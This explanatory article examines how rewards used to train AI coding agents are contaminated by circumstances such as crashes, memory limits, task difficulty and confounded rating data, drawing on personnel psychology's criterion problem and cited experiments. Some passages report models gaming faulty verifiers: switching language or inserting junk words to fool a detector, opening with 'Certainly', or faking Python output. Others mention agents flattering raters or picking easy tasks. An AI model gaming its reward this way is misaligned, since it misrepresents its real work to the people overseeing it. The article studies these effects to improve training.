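# When rewards credit an AI agent for circumstances instead of its conduct

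## The criterion problem and how AI agents are rewarded

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward should reflect how well the agent acted, but it also depends on circumstances such as how hard the task was, who did the scoring and whether the computer worked. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, call this difficulty the criterion problem and have struggled with it in measures of job performance since the early twentieth century.

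Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that crashes on empty input. It writes a correct fix and submits it. A testing program then runs the project's tests on a shared server, but halfway through, the server runs out of memory and the operating system stops the tests. The testing program finds no passing result and records a failure, so the agent's reward is 0. With more free memory, the same fix would have earned a 1.

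The fix is part of the agent's conduct, which includes its choices, actions and outputs. The memory shortage is a circumstance because it affected the reward but the agent did not cause it. If the fix itself had used up the memory, the score of zero would have been fair. Nobody could tell from the score alone which of the two had happened.

### How a reward changes an agent

A model's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. This rule is stored in the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers, and it assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen so far. Training repeats a loop many thousands of times. The agent makes an attempt, meaning one complete run at a task (technical papers call this a rollout, trajectory or episode), and receives a score. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the actions in that attempt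 become more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The agent uses the updated policy for its next attempts.

In its simplest form the shift is:

change in weights = η × (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy assigned to the action aₜ at step t, given the input sₜ. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the sum runs over every step of the attempt. R is the reward, the baseline b is the reward that the training program predicted, and R − b is the advantage. The small number η sets the size of the weight update.

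Suppose the coding agent repairs this kind of bug in half of its attempts, so b is 0.5. A correct fix on a healthy server has an advantage of +0.5, and every action that led to it becomes more likely. The same fix on the starved server has an advantage of −0.5, so training makes opening the right file, finding the fault and writing the fix less likely. The formula has no term for what caused the value of R. Such errors may average out over many attempts or permanently skew the policy, depending on how they are distributed.

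R can come from people, but seldom directly, because nobody can read millions of attempts. Instead, raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which output a rater would prefer. A common version gives each output a number r and puts the probability that a rater prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50 percent; if A's number is higher by 2, it is about 88 percent. The reward model can then score outputs that no person has looked at. In other setups, a language model rates the outputs using written grading instructions. Where a computer can check the result, developers use a verifier, a program that runs tests, compares an answer with a key or checks a proof. The verifier gives an outcome reward, often just 1 or 0.

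Ratings depend on an obvious circumstance, the rater, because a severe rater scores the same work lower than a lenient one. A verifier's score can also depend on circumstances, as the coding agent's zero did, even though verifiers seem more objective.

### The ultimate criterion and its substitutes

Psychologists encountered the criterion problem in their work on hiring tests. To find out whether a test picks good workers, a researcher correlates applicants' test scores with a later measure of their job performance, called the criterion. The study can be no better than that measure. According to Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, the first employers to try this had such high accident and turnover rates that the criterion seemed obvious, so researchers concentrated on the tests. By mid-century they had produced hundreds of studies, but had taken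 far more care over the tests than over the measures of performance. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that researchers had given the systematic study of criteria "little attention and less effort". Gottfredson quotes the psychologist Wherry's 1957 verdict that people in the field didn't know what they were doing but were "doing it very carefully". *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews 75 years of work on the subject.

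Much of the standard vocabulary dates from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces needed to select thousands of pilots, navigators and bombardiers. Thorndike's textbook *Personnel selection* (1949) was based on a report from that program. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), the book uses the term "ultimate criterion" for the full goal that a selection or training program is meant to serve in the end. For a bombardier, that might be hitting the target every time in combat, but even this is incomplete because bombardiers also had to fire guns. *Study of the Literature on Criteria* (1952), a digest by the US Army's Adjutant General's Office, describes such goals as usually multiple, often impossible to quantify, and a matter of reasoning rather than data.

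Nobody can measure the ultimate criterion in full, so researchers use a substitute they can measure, called the actual criterion. The Army digest sorts these substitutes partly by when they become available, with immediate criteria first and intermediate ones later. For pilots, graduation from primary flying school was an early substitute for performance in combat, and gunnery scores and ratings by superior officers were later ones.

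There seems to be no published work that applies this scheme to AI training as a whole, but it carries over to a coding agent easily enough. The ultimate criterion is a code change that does what users needed, breaks nothing else and is readable to the next programmer. Test results arrive within minutes, a maintainer's decision to accept the change may take days, and it can take years to learn whether the code holds up. Training requires many scores quickly, so developers have a strong incentive to use whichever measure is available first.

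Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* uses the example of an administrative assistant to explain how to judge a substitute measure. The office measures typing speed, punctuality and dealings with clients, which are all part of doing the job well. This overlap is the measure's relevance, which Brown defines as the share of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. Nobody can calculate that share exactly, because the ultimate criterion has not been measured. The measure is deficient because it leaves out filing, writing and creativity, and contaminated because its scores also reflect how attractive and well liked the assistant is.

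Brown counts both random measurement error and systematic bias as contamination. Random error weakens every correlation, but a researcher with enough cases can still find the true ones. Systematic bias can produce a convincing correlation with the wrong thing. The wartime psychologists pointed out that a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school quite well and be useless for picking combat gunners. For the same reason, the National Research Council considers contamination most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictors, meaning the tests under study. In AI training, the agent's actions replace the predictors, so a memory shortage that occurs mainly when the agent has written thorough tests is more serious than one that occurs at random.

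Contamination covers more than circumstances. When an agent earns a higher reward by flattering its rater, the reward is contaminated even though it comes from the agent's own conduct, because nobody wanted the flattery. Circumstances such as a crashed server, an easy task or a severe rater also contaminate the reward, but the agent doesn't cause them.

### Brogden and Taylor's four biases

Brogden and Taylor sorted the faults of a criterion into four kinds, including deficiency and contamination. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the main US society of industrial-organizational psychologists, still uses their list. As a military example of deficiency, the National Research Council notes that training grades may leave out equipment handling, which can be crucial on the job. A test suite that never checks speed or security is deficient in the same way, because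 slow or unsafe code can get full marks. SIOP illustrates contamination with a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and therefore rates that employee's decisions more highly. The coding agent's memory shortage is also contamination, although it lowered the score rather than raising it.

Brogden and Taylor also warned about unequal scale units. On a five-point appraisal form, going from 2 to 3 may only require turning up on time, while going from 4 to 5 takes a year of outstanding work. Similarly, an agent's reward might be the share of ten tests that its code passes, where nine of the tests check trivial cases. A few easy lines would earn 0.9, and solving the actual problem would add only 0.1. Training uses these scores without adjusting for difficulty, so it rewards the trivial part nine times as much.

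The remaining bias is wrong weighting, which SIOP lists as criterion distortion. In the Army Air Forces, instructors rated airplane commanders on about ten traits and also said how much each trait mattered for the job. They consistently put likeableness last, yet it correlated more strongly with their overall ratings than any other trait did. An AI agent's reward weights are explicit, but developers can still get them wrong. Suppose a reward is 30 percent test results and 70 percent a model rater's score for style. A clumsy patch that passes every test and scores 0.4 for style gets 0.58, which is less than the 0.63 for a well-written patch that fails every test and scores 0.9 for style.

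A real case can fit more than one category. An easy task is a circumstance that raises the score, so it contaminates the score. It also makes the units unequal, because a 1 on an easy task stands for less than a 1 on a hard one.

### Conditions the worker does not control

One of the longest-standing complaints about performance measures is that plain counts of output partly reflect circumstances the worker doesn't control. A salesperson's revenue depends on the territory, the competition, the price list and the company's advertising, as well as on the selling. By the 1920s employment psychologists were warning that output counts are hardly better for routine factory work. Raw materials vary, machines set the pace, breakdowns interrupt the flow, inspectors tighten or relax their standards, and a supervisor with trouble at home makes unreasonable demands. *Job Performance*, a present-day textbook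 chapter, gives the example of the hardest worker on the floor, whose numbers are poor because the machine keeps breaking down. Psychologists often call this opportunity bias, because the workers did not have the same opportunity to score well. Gottfredson lists it among the standard criticisms of production records and sales figures, along with the complaint that they cover only part of the job.

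Wartime bombing records show that an objective score can carry very little information about the person being scored. A practice bomb lands at a measurable distance from its target, so the score doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Army Air Forces psychologists checked whether bombardiers who did well on some missions also did well on others. Across their estimates from routine training, the median correlation was .08, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none. An experiment that controlled the airplane, the pilot, the bombsight and the altitude did little better, with correlations between −.08 and .18. The psychologists attributed this partly to changing conditions between missions and thought the rest was probably the men's own inconsistency, so the figures don't show how much was opportunity bias.

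The Army Research Institute's *Study of the Literature on Criteria*, a companion to the Army digest, collects several remedies from the early psychological literature: making the units of work comparable or correcting for the differences statistically, gathering the data under uniform conditions, and averaging over a long period. AI developers can try versions of all of these.

A person can also rate the performance. Unlike a camera, a check pilot in the next seat can allow for turbulence, and a rater who read the server's log would know not to blame the coding agent. But raters introduce their own bias, and the wartime psychologists doubted that the trade-off was worthwhile, at least for summing up a whole period of training. An organization also cannot simply substitute one kind of measure for the other. Brown cites a 1995 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Bommer and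 colleagues, which found a corrected correlation of only .389 between objective and subjective measures of performance.

The psychologist John Campbell distinguishes performance, which is behavior, from effectiveness, which is an evaluation of results that also depend on other things. *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* (Campbell and Wiernik, 2015) defines performance as the "things that people actually do" that help an organization reach its goals. Sales, salary and stock price are outcomes, and they count as performance only if the individual controls them almost completely. Mental work counts as behavior, so an answer or a decision can be performance.

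On this view, the coding agent's patch is performance and the test result is effectiveness. Campbell's exception is also useful for AI. The outcome closely reflects the agent's conduct when the agent solves a mathematics problem and a verifier compares its final number with the key, but it can reflect conduct much less closely when the agent has to book a flight on a live website.

The definition still requires judgment. Campbell and Wiernik say explicitly that someone has to identify which actions serve the organization's goals, and someone has to rate how well the person carried them out. Rewarding conduct rather than results would remove luck from the score, but the score would again depend on a rater, or at least on a rater's standards.

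### Where a worker and an AI agent differ

Personnel psychologists have mostly used criteria to study workers. A bad criterion might lead a company to adopt a bad hiring test, but measuring the workers did not change them. Gottfredson argues that random error does little harm in that use. With a large enough sample, a noisy criterion leads to the same choice of hiring tests as a precise one, and only shrinks their weights in proportion. Error does more harm once the organization uses the measure to pay, promote or counsel people, because the organization then rewards them partly for noise.

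AI training is much closer to pay than to test selection, but it changes behavior more directly than pay does. A saleswoman who gets a large bonus in a boom year can recognize that the boom was the reason and keep selling exactly as before. The basic training update has no step that discounts the reward for circumstances in this way. Even if the agent's own log clearly showed the out-of-memory error, the advantage would still be −0.5, and the update would change the weights accordingly.

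The statistics do not transfer either. To personnel researchers, a measure's reliability usually means how consistently it tells people apart, whereas training compares attempts by one policy or by slightly different versions of it. The bombardiers' .08 is a good reason to distrust a score that merely looks objective, but it does not estimate the noise in a coding agent's test results.

AI developers have a large advantage over people who evaluate human workers, because they can save a project and the machine it runs on, copy both, and start thousands of attempts from the same point. A salesperson can't repeat the same quarter, and would remember the first time even if they could. The Army Air Forces psychologists worked hard to get even roughly identical conditions. They had student navigators fly in formation so that each faced the same flight, with two graduate navigators in the lead plane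 to supply the correct positions. They also planned to have 100 student bombardiers drop 450 bombs each under controlled conditions, but the war ended after about 70.

Copying the starting point controls only how an attempt begins. Two attempts can start with identical files and still run on servers with different amounts of free memory.

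## When a contaminated reward changes what the agent learns

Servers with different amounts of free memory will give different scores to equally good work. Random differences cancel out over enough attempts. But if memory runs short mostly when the agent works carefully, the agent learns to be less careful, and further training makes the problem worse.

### Why independent luck cancels out

Write the reward as R = C + Z, where C is what the agent's conduct earned and Z is what circumstances added or took away. Let s be the situation, meaning everything the agent has seen when it chooses an action a. Averaged over many attempts (E stands for the average), the update has two parts:

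E[R ∇ log π(a | s)] = E[C ∇ log π(a | s)] + E[Z ∇ log π(a | s)]

Suppose that in any given situation, Z is independent of the action. Its average can then move outside the sum over possible actions:

E[Z ∇ log π(a | s)] = E[Z | s] × Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, π ∇ log π equals ∇π, so the sum on the right is the gradient of all the action probabilities added together. They always add up to 1, whatever the weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The circumstance therefore contributes nothing to the average update. (The baseline b drops out for the same reason, which is why the formula omits it.)

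Luck still affects each individual update. If Z is also independent of C, it adds Var(Z | s) × E‖∇ log π‖² to the variance of the update from one attempt. Averaging over n attempts divides this added variance by n, so offsetting independent luck takes more computing time.

The words "in any given situation" matter because an agent that notices a slow server may decide to run fewer tests, so few tests and slow servers go together across all attempts. But the server was already slow when the agent chose, and would have been the same whether the agent ran the tests or skipped them, so the slowness itself doesn't favor either choice.

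The cancellation fails when the action changes the luck that follows. Let c(s, a) be the average merit of action a in state s, and z(s, a) the average luck that comes with it. The update depends only on the sum c(s, a) + z(s, a), so 0.1 of extra luck reinforces an action as much as 0.1 of extra merit.

### Two methods on a crashing server

Suppose a coding agent has two ways of fixing bugs. Method A is careful and succeeds 70% of the time, while method B is quick and succeeds 60% of the time. In the simplest possible policy, a single weight θ sets the probability p of choosing A, through p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The average update is then

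average change in θ = η × p(1 − p) × (average reward of A − average reward of B)

If the agent starts out choosing each method half the time, this comes to 0.025η, and A becomes more likely.

Now suppose the servers crash in 20% of attempts, whichever method the agent uses, and the verifier records every crash as a failure. A's score falls to 56% and B's to 48%. Crashes only change the reward for attempts that would have succeeded, so A loses 14 points and B loses 12. The lost reward therefore depends on the action, even though the crashes don't. But both methods lose the same fraction of their score, so A stays ahead and the agent still learns to prefer it, but more slowly.

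Suppose instead that A's runs take longer and crash 30% of the time, while B's crash 10%. A scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and B scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, so training makes B, the worse method, more likely. The last column of the table gives the number of attempts needed for the gap to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the gap).

| Crashes | A scores | B scores | A's lead | Attempts per method |
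|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | +10 points | 180 |
| 20% of all attempts | 56% | 48% | +8 points | about 310 |
| 30% of A's, 10% of B's | 49% | 54% | −5 points | about 800 |

More data reduces the risk that B wrongly comes out ahead when crashes are uniform, but increases it when they are uneven. In a batch with 100 attempts by each method, B would come out ahead by chance about 11% of the time with uniform crashes, compared with 6% without crashes. Uneven crashes would put B ahead in about 74% of batches of that size, and in about 99% of batches with 1,000 attempts by each method.

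Servers that restart at random, at a constant rate, will produce the uneven pattern if A runs about 3.4 times as long as B. Whether the result is a mistake depends on where the agent will work later. If users' machines restart just as often, finishing quickly is part of doing the job well, and B is the better method. If only the training servers are unreliable, the agent has learned to cope with a problem that its users don't have.

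Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed verifiers that make random mistakes. Their key quantity is J, the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. For a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, they model the probability q of a wrong solution as

dq/dt = −η × (J / σ) × q²(1 − q)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong solutions die out. If J is zero the agent learns nothing, and if J is negative the wrong solutions take over. When they trained a small Qwen language model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

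A uniform 20% crash rate gives J = 0.8. By the paper's rule of thumb, training should take about 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as long to reach the same performance. But the same equations imply a larger delay near the end of training. With false rejections, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and without them it shrinks in proportion to 1/t². This is because the algorithm divides each advantage by σ. Normally σ approaches zero as the agent nears perfection, which amplifies the signal from its last few mistakes. The crashes keep σ at about 0.4, which limits that amplification.

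This analysis assumes that the verifier treats all correct solutions alike. With the uneven crashes, a correct fix passes 70% of the time if it came from A and 90% if it came from B. If the agent uses both methods equally, J is about 0.79, almost the same as before, but the agent learns the opposite lesson.

Personnel psychologists warn about contamination that correlates with the predictors for the same reason. A hiring test's covariance with C + Z is its covariance with C plus its covariance with Z, so a Z uncorrelated with the test adds nothing. The average policy update is also a covariance, between the reward and ∇ log π, so it splits the same way. The National Research Council, following the psychologist Lee Cronbach, singles out contamination that makes one predictor look more valid and another less valid. The uneven crashes similarly make B look better and A look worse.

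A contaminated reward can harm training in three ways. Training may update the agent before luck has evened out. The agent's actions may change how often it encounters a circumstance, as A's long runs do. Or the reward may come from a model trained on past records in which good work and good circumstances happened to go together.

### Acting on luck too early

The obvious objection to these concerns is that luck averages out, and a theorem supports it. *Small steps no more* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, considers an agent that repeatedly picks from a fixed list of actions with noisy rewards. It proves that the simplest policy-gradient algorithm ends up choosing the action with the highest average reward with probability 1, for any constant learning rate. Each update for an action a includes the factor 1 − π(a), where π(a) is the probability of choosing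 it, so learning slows as that probability approaches 1. The algorithm therefore never settles on one action so quickly that it stops trying the others.

The theorem covers single choices rather than long tasks, assumes that no two actions are equally good, and describes what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity. It guarantees that the agent will settle on the action with the highest average *reward*, including any contamination, which is B when crashes are uneven.

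Even when the luck is independent of the action, training can go wrong if it moves too fast. *Small steps no more* notes that some algorithms designed to converge sooner have some probability of settling on a worse action and never sampling the others again. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that noise isn't the whole explanation, because policies trained with different baselines developed differently even when their updates had equal variance. With a low baseline, almost any reward counts as a success, so the agent keeps repeating whatever it happened to try first, which the paper calls committal behavior. A high baseline makes the agent try other actions.

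Circumstances can have the same effect as a baseline that is too low. If a lenient rater adds 0.3 to every score and the baseline hasn't caught up, every advantage is 0.3 too high. The bonus's effect cancels out on average, but in any one run it strengthens the actions that the agent happened to take during the lenient period.

Timing also helps explain Gottfredson's point that noise does more harm in setting pay than in choosing a hiring test. A company choosing a test can wait until all the data are in, while a company setting pay acts on each error as it comes. AI training resembles both. It averages over far more attempts than a hiring study has workers, but it updates the policy after each batch, and the updated policy determines what the next batch contains.

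That feedback can bias a learner's estimates even when good and bad luck are equally likely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries an option twice. Its payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten more tries shrink an initial average of +1 to about +0.17 on average, while one more try only brings an initial average of −1 up to about −0.67.

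The bias disappears with enough tries. Denrell's learners also keep explicit averages, which a policy does not. But a policy, like those learners, takes low-scoring actions less often, so training includes fewer tries that could correct a score lowered by bad luck. If several early crashes happen to occur while the agent is using method A, it will use A less and take longer to learn how good A is. The size of this effect in language-model agents is still unknown.

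Many practical training programs also depart from the simple formula by using clipping, which limits how far an update can move the probability of an action. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied rewards decided by a coin flip. The average advantage is then zero, and under the standard approximation the variety of the model's answers should stay constant. In the experiments it fell, because clipping made the model more deterministic. So luck that is independent of conduct can still change how an agent behaves, even if it can't teach the agent what good work is.

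### Choosing the circumstances

When someone else assigns the bug, its difficulty is part of the situation and cancels out of the average update. It doesn't cancel out when the agent can choose a bug from a list. Suppose the agent fixes 90% of the simple bugs it tries and 40% of the hard ones. Choosing a simple bug then earns 0.5 more reward on average. By the formula for θ, this pushes the agent toward simple bugs five times as strongly as A's real advantage over B pushes it toward careful work. The agent could become very good at finding simple bugs while hardly improving at fixing bugs.

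The same applies to timing. An agent that can decide when to start a long test run may learn to wait until the servers are quiet, which reduces its exposure to a load it can't control. Similarly, a salesperson who can't change a poor territory may be able to transfer out of it, and will then have better sales figures without selling any better.

The best experimental evidence concerns faulty verifiers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models solved about 20% of the problems at the start and about 90% after training with a correct verifier. They then added faults to the verifier. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy, in line with Rad and colleagues.

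One of the faults was a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. The two models could not repair the verifier, but they learned to avoid the fault. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that disrupted the language-detection program. Both could then learn arithmetic.

Faults in the agent's favor did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to start with that word, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the magic word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. Their accuracy fell almost to zero. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage as the average true advantage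 of the outputs that contain it:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs containing pattern t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would assign. Patterns that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative. If it was positive, they usually led to a plateau, because the behavior that came with them was still partly useful.

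The overall error rate did not reliably predict the training results. One faulty verifier accepted answers that were close to the correct value on either side. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start of training, but its results were worse. The error rate also changed as the models learned. With the two-sided tolerance, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Measures of human performance may also become less accurate once rewards depend on them. Gottfredson cites a 1983 finding by Bartlett that the same performance measure sometimes gave uncorrelated scores when used for research and for appraisal.

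A wrong answer key is harder to overcome because the same error recurs every time the agent attempts the problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on completely wrong keys reduced accuracy, although some earlier work had concluded that training could tolerate them. They rechecked one widely cited dataset of supposedly wrong answers, found that at least 16% were correct, and trained again without those. Accuracy on three sets of competition-style mathematics problems was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct keys, and no better than when the model earned a reward just for putting its answer in a box.

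The wrong answers in that dataset came from the same model that Zhu and Kang were training, so they matched mistakes the model already tended to make. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answer keys than on the right ones. This is an extreme case of contamination correlated with conduct, because the agent gets the most reward for repeating its old mistakes.

Human errors also harmed training. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The kind of noise therefore explains part of the disagreement over how much noise training can tolerate. Studies that flip rewards at random find that training tolerates a lot of noise, but the errors in a typical answer key are the same every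 time it is used.

### Learning a reward from past records

When an agent makes its own attempts, it chooses each action using only what it has seen, so a hidden circumstance can't influence the choice. Hidden luck therefore cancels out unless the action affects it. In records of other people's choices, hidden luck may not cancel out, because those people may have known things that the records leave out.

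*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a pavement. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. If the farmer only looks at days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, the slipperiness on those days partly reflects the season's weather. To find the sprinkler's own effect, the farmer has to set it to ten minutes regardless of the season. Statisticians call the season a confounder because it affects both the supposed cause and the result.

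A reward model trained on old coding records could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a careful method succeeds on 90% of easy bugs and 50% of hard ones, while a quick method succeeds on 80% and 40%. Programmers used the careful method on four hard bugs for every easy one, and the quick method on four easy bugs for every hard one. The records then show a 58% success rate for the careful method and 72% for the quick one, even though the careful method is ten points better on both kinds of bug. A reward model that has no information about how hard each bug was will give higher scores to quick work. Once training uses those scores, the bias no longer averages out, because the reward model gives the same output the same wrong score every time.

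Human preference data can also be confounded. Chatbot companies often collect it by having users write a prompt and choose between two answers, so the person who rates the answers also determines what they are about. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask specialized questions and like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model could learn from this to reward jargon in general, even though it only suited the people who were asking.

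Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a public dataset of conversations rated for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The helpfulness raters had mostly written ordinary requests, while the harmlessness raters had mostly tried to provoke harmful replies. Another research team had added artificial ratings for how each group would have judged the other's conversations, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how closely the type of prompt matched the rater's goal. When the two matched perfectly in the training data, all three of their reward models did well on familiar combinations. On mismatched ones, such as a harmlessness rater judging an ordinary request, the models picked the preferred answer less than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases.

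Good qualities can also be hard to tell apart because they occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built preferences by weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They tested the reward models on answers where the two qualities conflicted. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, and 57.8% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63.

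A much simpler task shows what such a model may have learned instead. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models to pick the odd one out from five foods. In the training examples for one category, four items might be fruits and the fifth something else. The rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" is always right on those examples, but it can't pick out the sauce from four vegetables. On new categories, the ordinary reward models often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

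Researchers have proposed several remedies in the past two years, mostly for reward models that favor long, flattering or well-formatted answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates extra pairs of answers to help the model separate real quality from features that merely accompany it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training penalty to discourage reliance on such features, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a way to split the model's internal representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that shouldn't. Length and flattery are conduct rather than circumstances, but a reward model can learn either kind of error from features that happen to occur together in its data. These methods might therefore help with records affected by crashes or easy tasks, although this seems untested.

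Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses short explanations such as "avoids collisions" to direct the reward model to the features that mattered. When the accidental correlations changed between training and testing, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods.

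Kobalczyk and van der Schaar got better results on mismatched cases by training the reward model to ignore clues about the type of prompt, but they argue that changing the model can only partly solve the problem. They would rather change how companies collect the data, ideally by assigning prompts to raters at random. Their models were also trained on data that recorded each rater's goal. Ordinary preference records usually omit it, so a reward model trained on them can't adjust for it.

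## Faults and resource limits in the agent's environment

Faults in an agent's environment, such as server crashes, often leave a record, which a rater's goals usually don't. Developers can look for these faults, count them, and remove the affected attempts from training, but this is complicated because agents can cause faults too.

### How a fault becomes a zero

A coding agent works in an isolated environment called a sandbox. The sandbox is usually a container, a bundle of files and programs with its own limits on memory, disk space and processing power. An attempt can take dozens of steps, and a fault at any step can ruin it. The verifier's tests also need the right input files, settings and software versions.

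A careful verifier treats a missing result as a failure. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of iCoder, a model that writes chip designs and programs for graphics processors. (An AI agent ran most of the experiments, following procedures that people had written.) The simulator that checked the chip designs sometimes quit before it had finished. At first the verifier counted a run with no error message as a success, so it rewarded designs that had not been fully checked. The retained version gives a reward of 1 only if the simulator explicitly reports a pass.

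That rule closes the loophole, but it also scores a fault as 0 unless the verifier recognizes it. In two of iCoder's test suites, tests failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the agent's design. In one, the test program tried to open a missing input file before it reached the design. In the other, the simulator was the wrong version and supported different features of the design language.

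Such faults can be common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a coding model whose early training often crashed or improved only slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it, then checked a sample of early attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one fault caused by the sandbox, not the model. Container files had filled the servers' disks to about 95%, and the constant clean-up slowed some sandboxes so much that 6–7% of attempts timed out. Wrong system settings made the verifier give the wrong result on 6–7% of samples. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with blank output for about 40 steps in a row.

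Repairs brought each of the two main problems below 1% and the overall fault rate below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. Other changes to the training may have helped, since this is a before-and-after comparison. But the result suggests that a team can spend a long time improving an algorithm when the real problem is a fault in the environment, such as a full disk.

### How a memory limit changes the score

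Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much an agent's score depends on the resources it gets. While running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the company noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

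The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the limit temporarily. Anthropic then tested the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

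| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| 3 times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising resources to about three times the specified amount mostly prevented crashes. It barely affected success, because most attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

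One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The same decision to install the packages can therefore earn a reward of 1 on a large machine and 0 on a small one. The crash is hard to classify as either conduct or circumstance because the agent's choice and the memory limit caused it together. As with servers that restart, the right reward depends on the machines that users have.

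The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with 10 attempts at each. Scores again rose with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline amount. The company has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally. The cause is probably that the model's servers respond more slowly when busy.

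Anthropic advises benchmark makers to specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. It also suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match. These experiments tested finished models, but a training program that uses the same strict limits will give some of the same undeserved zeros and then update the agent on them.

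### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Scores also vary when developers keep every setting the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Many papers report a single run, so a claimed improvement of two or three points could be luck.

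One of the settings was temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next word and should in theory repeat itself exactly. One model's runs at this setting still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, with an average of 22.3%. Runs can differ because the software that runs large models introduces tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else the hardware is processing, and because tools can vary in their output and timing. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which the model tried different solutions.

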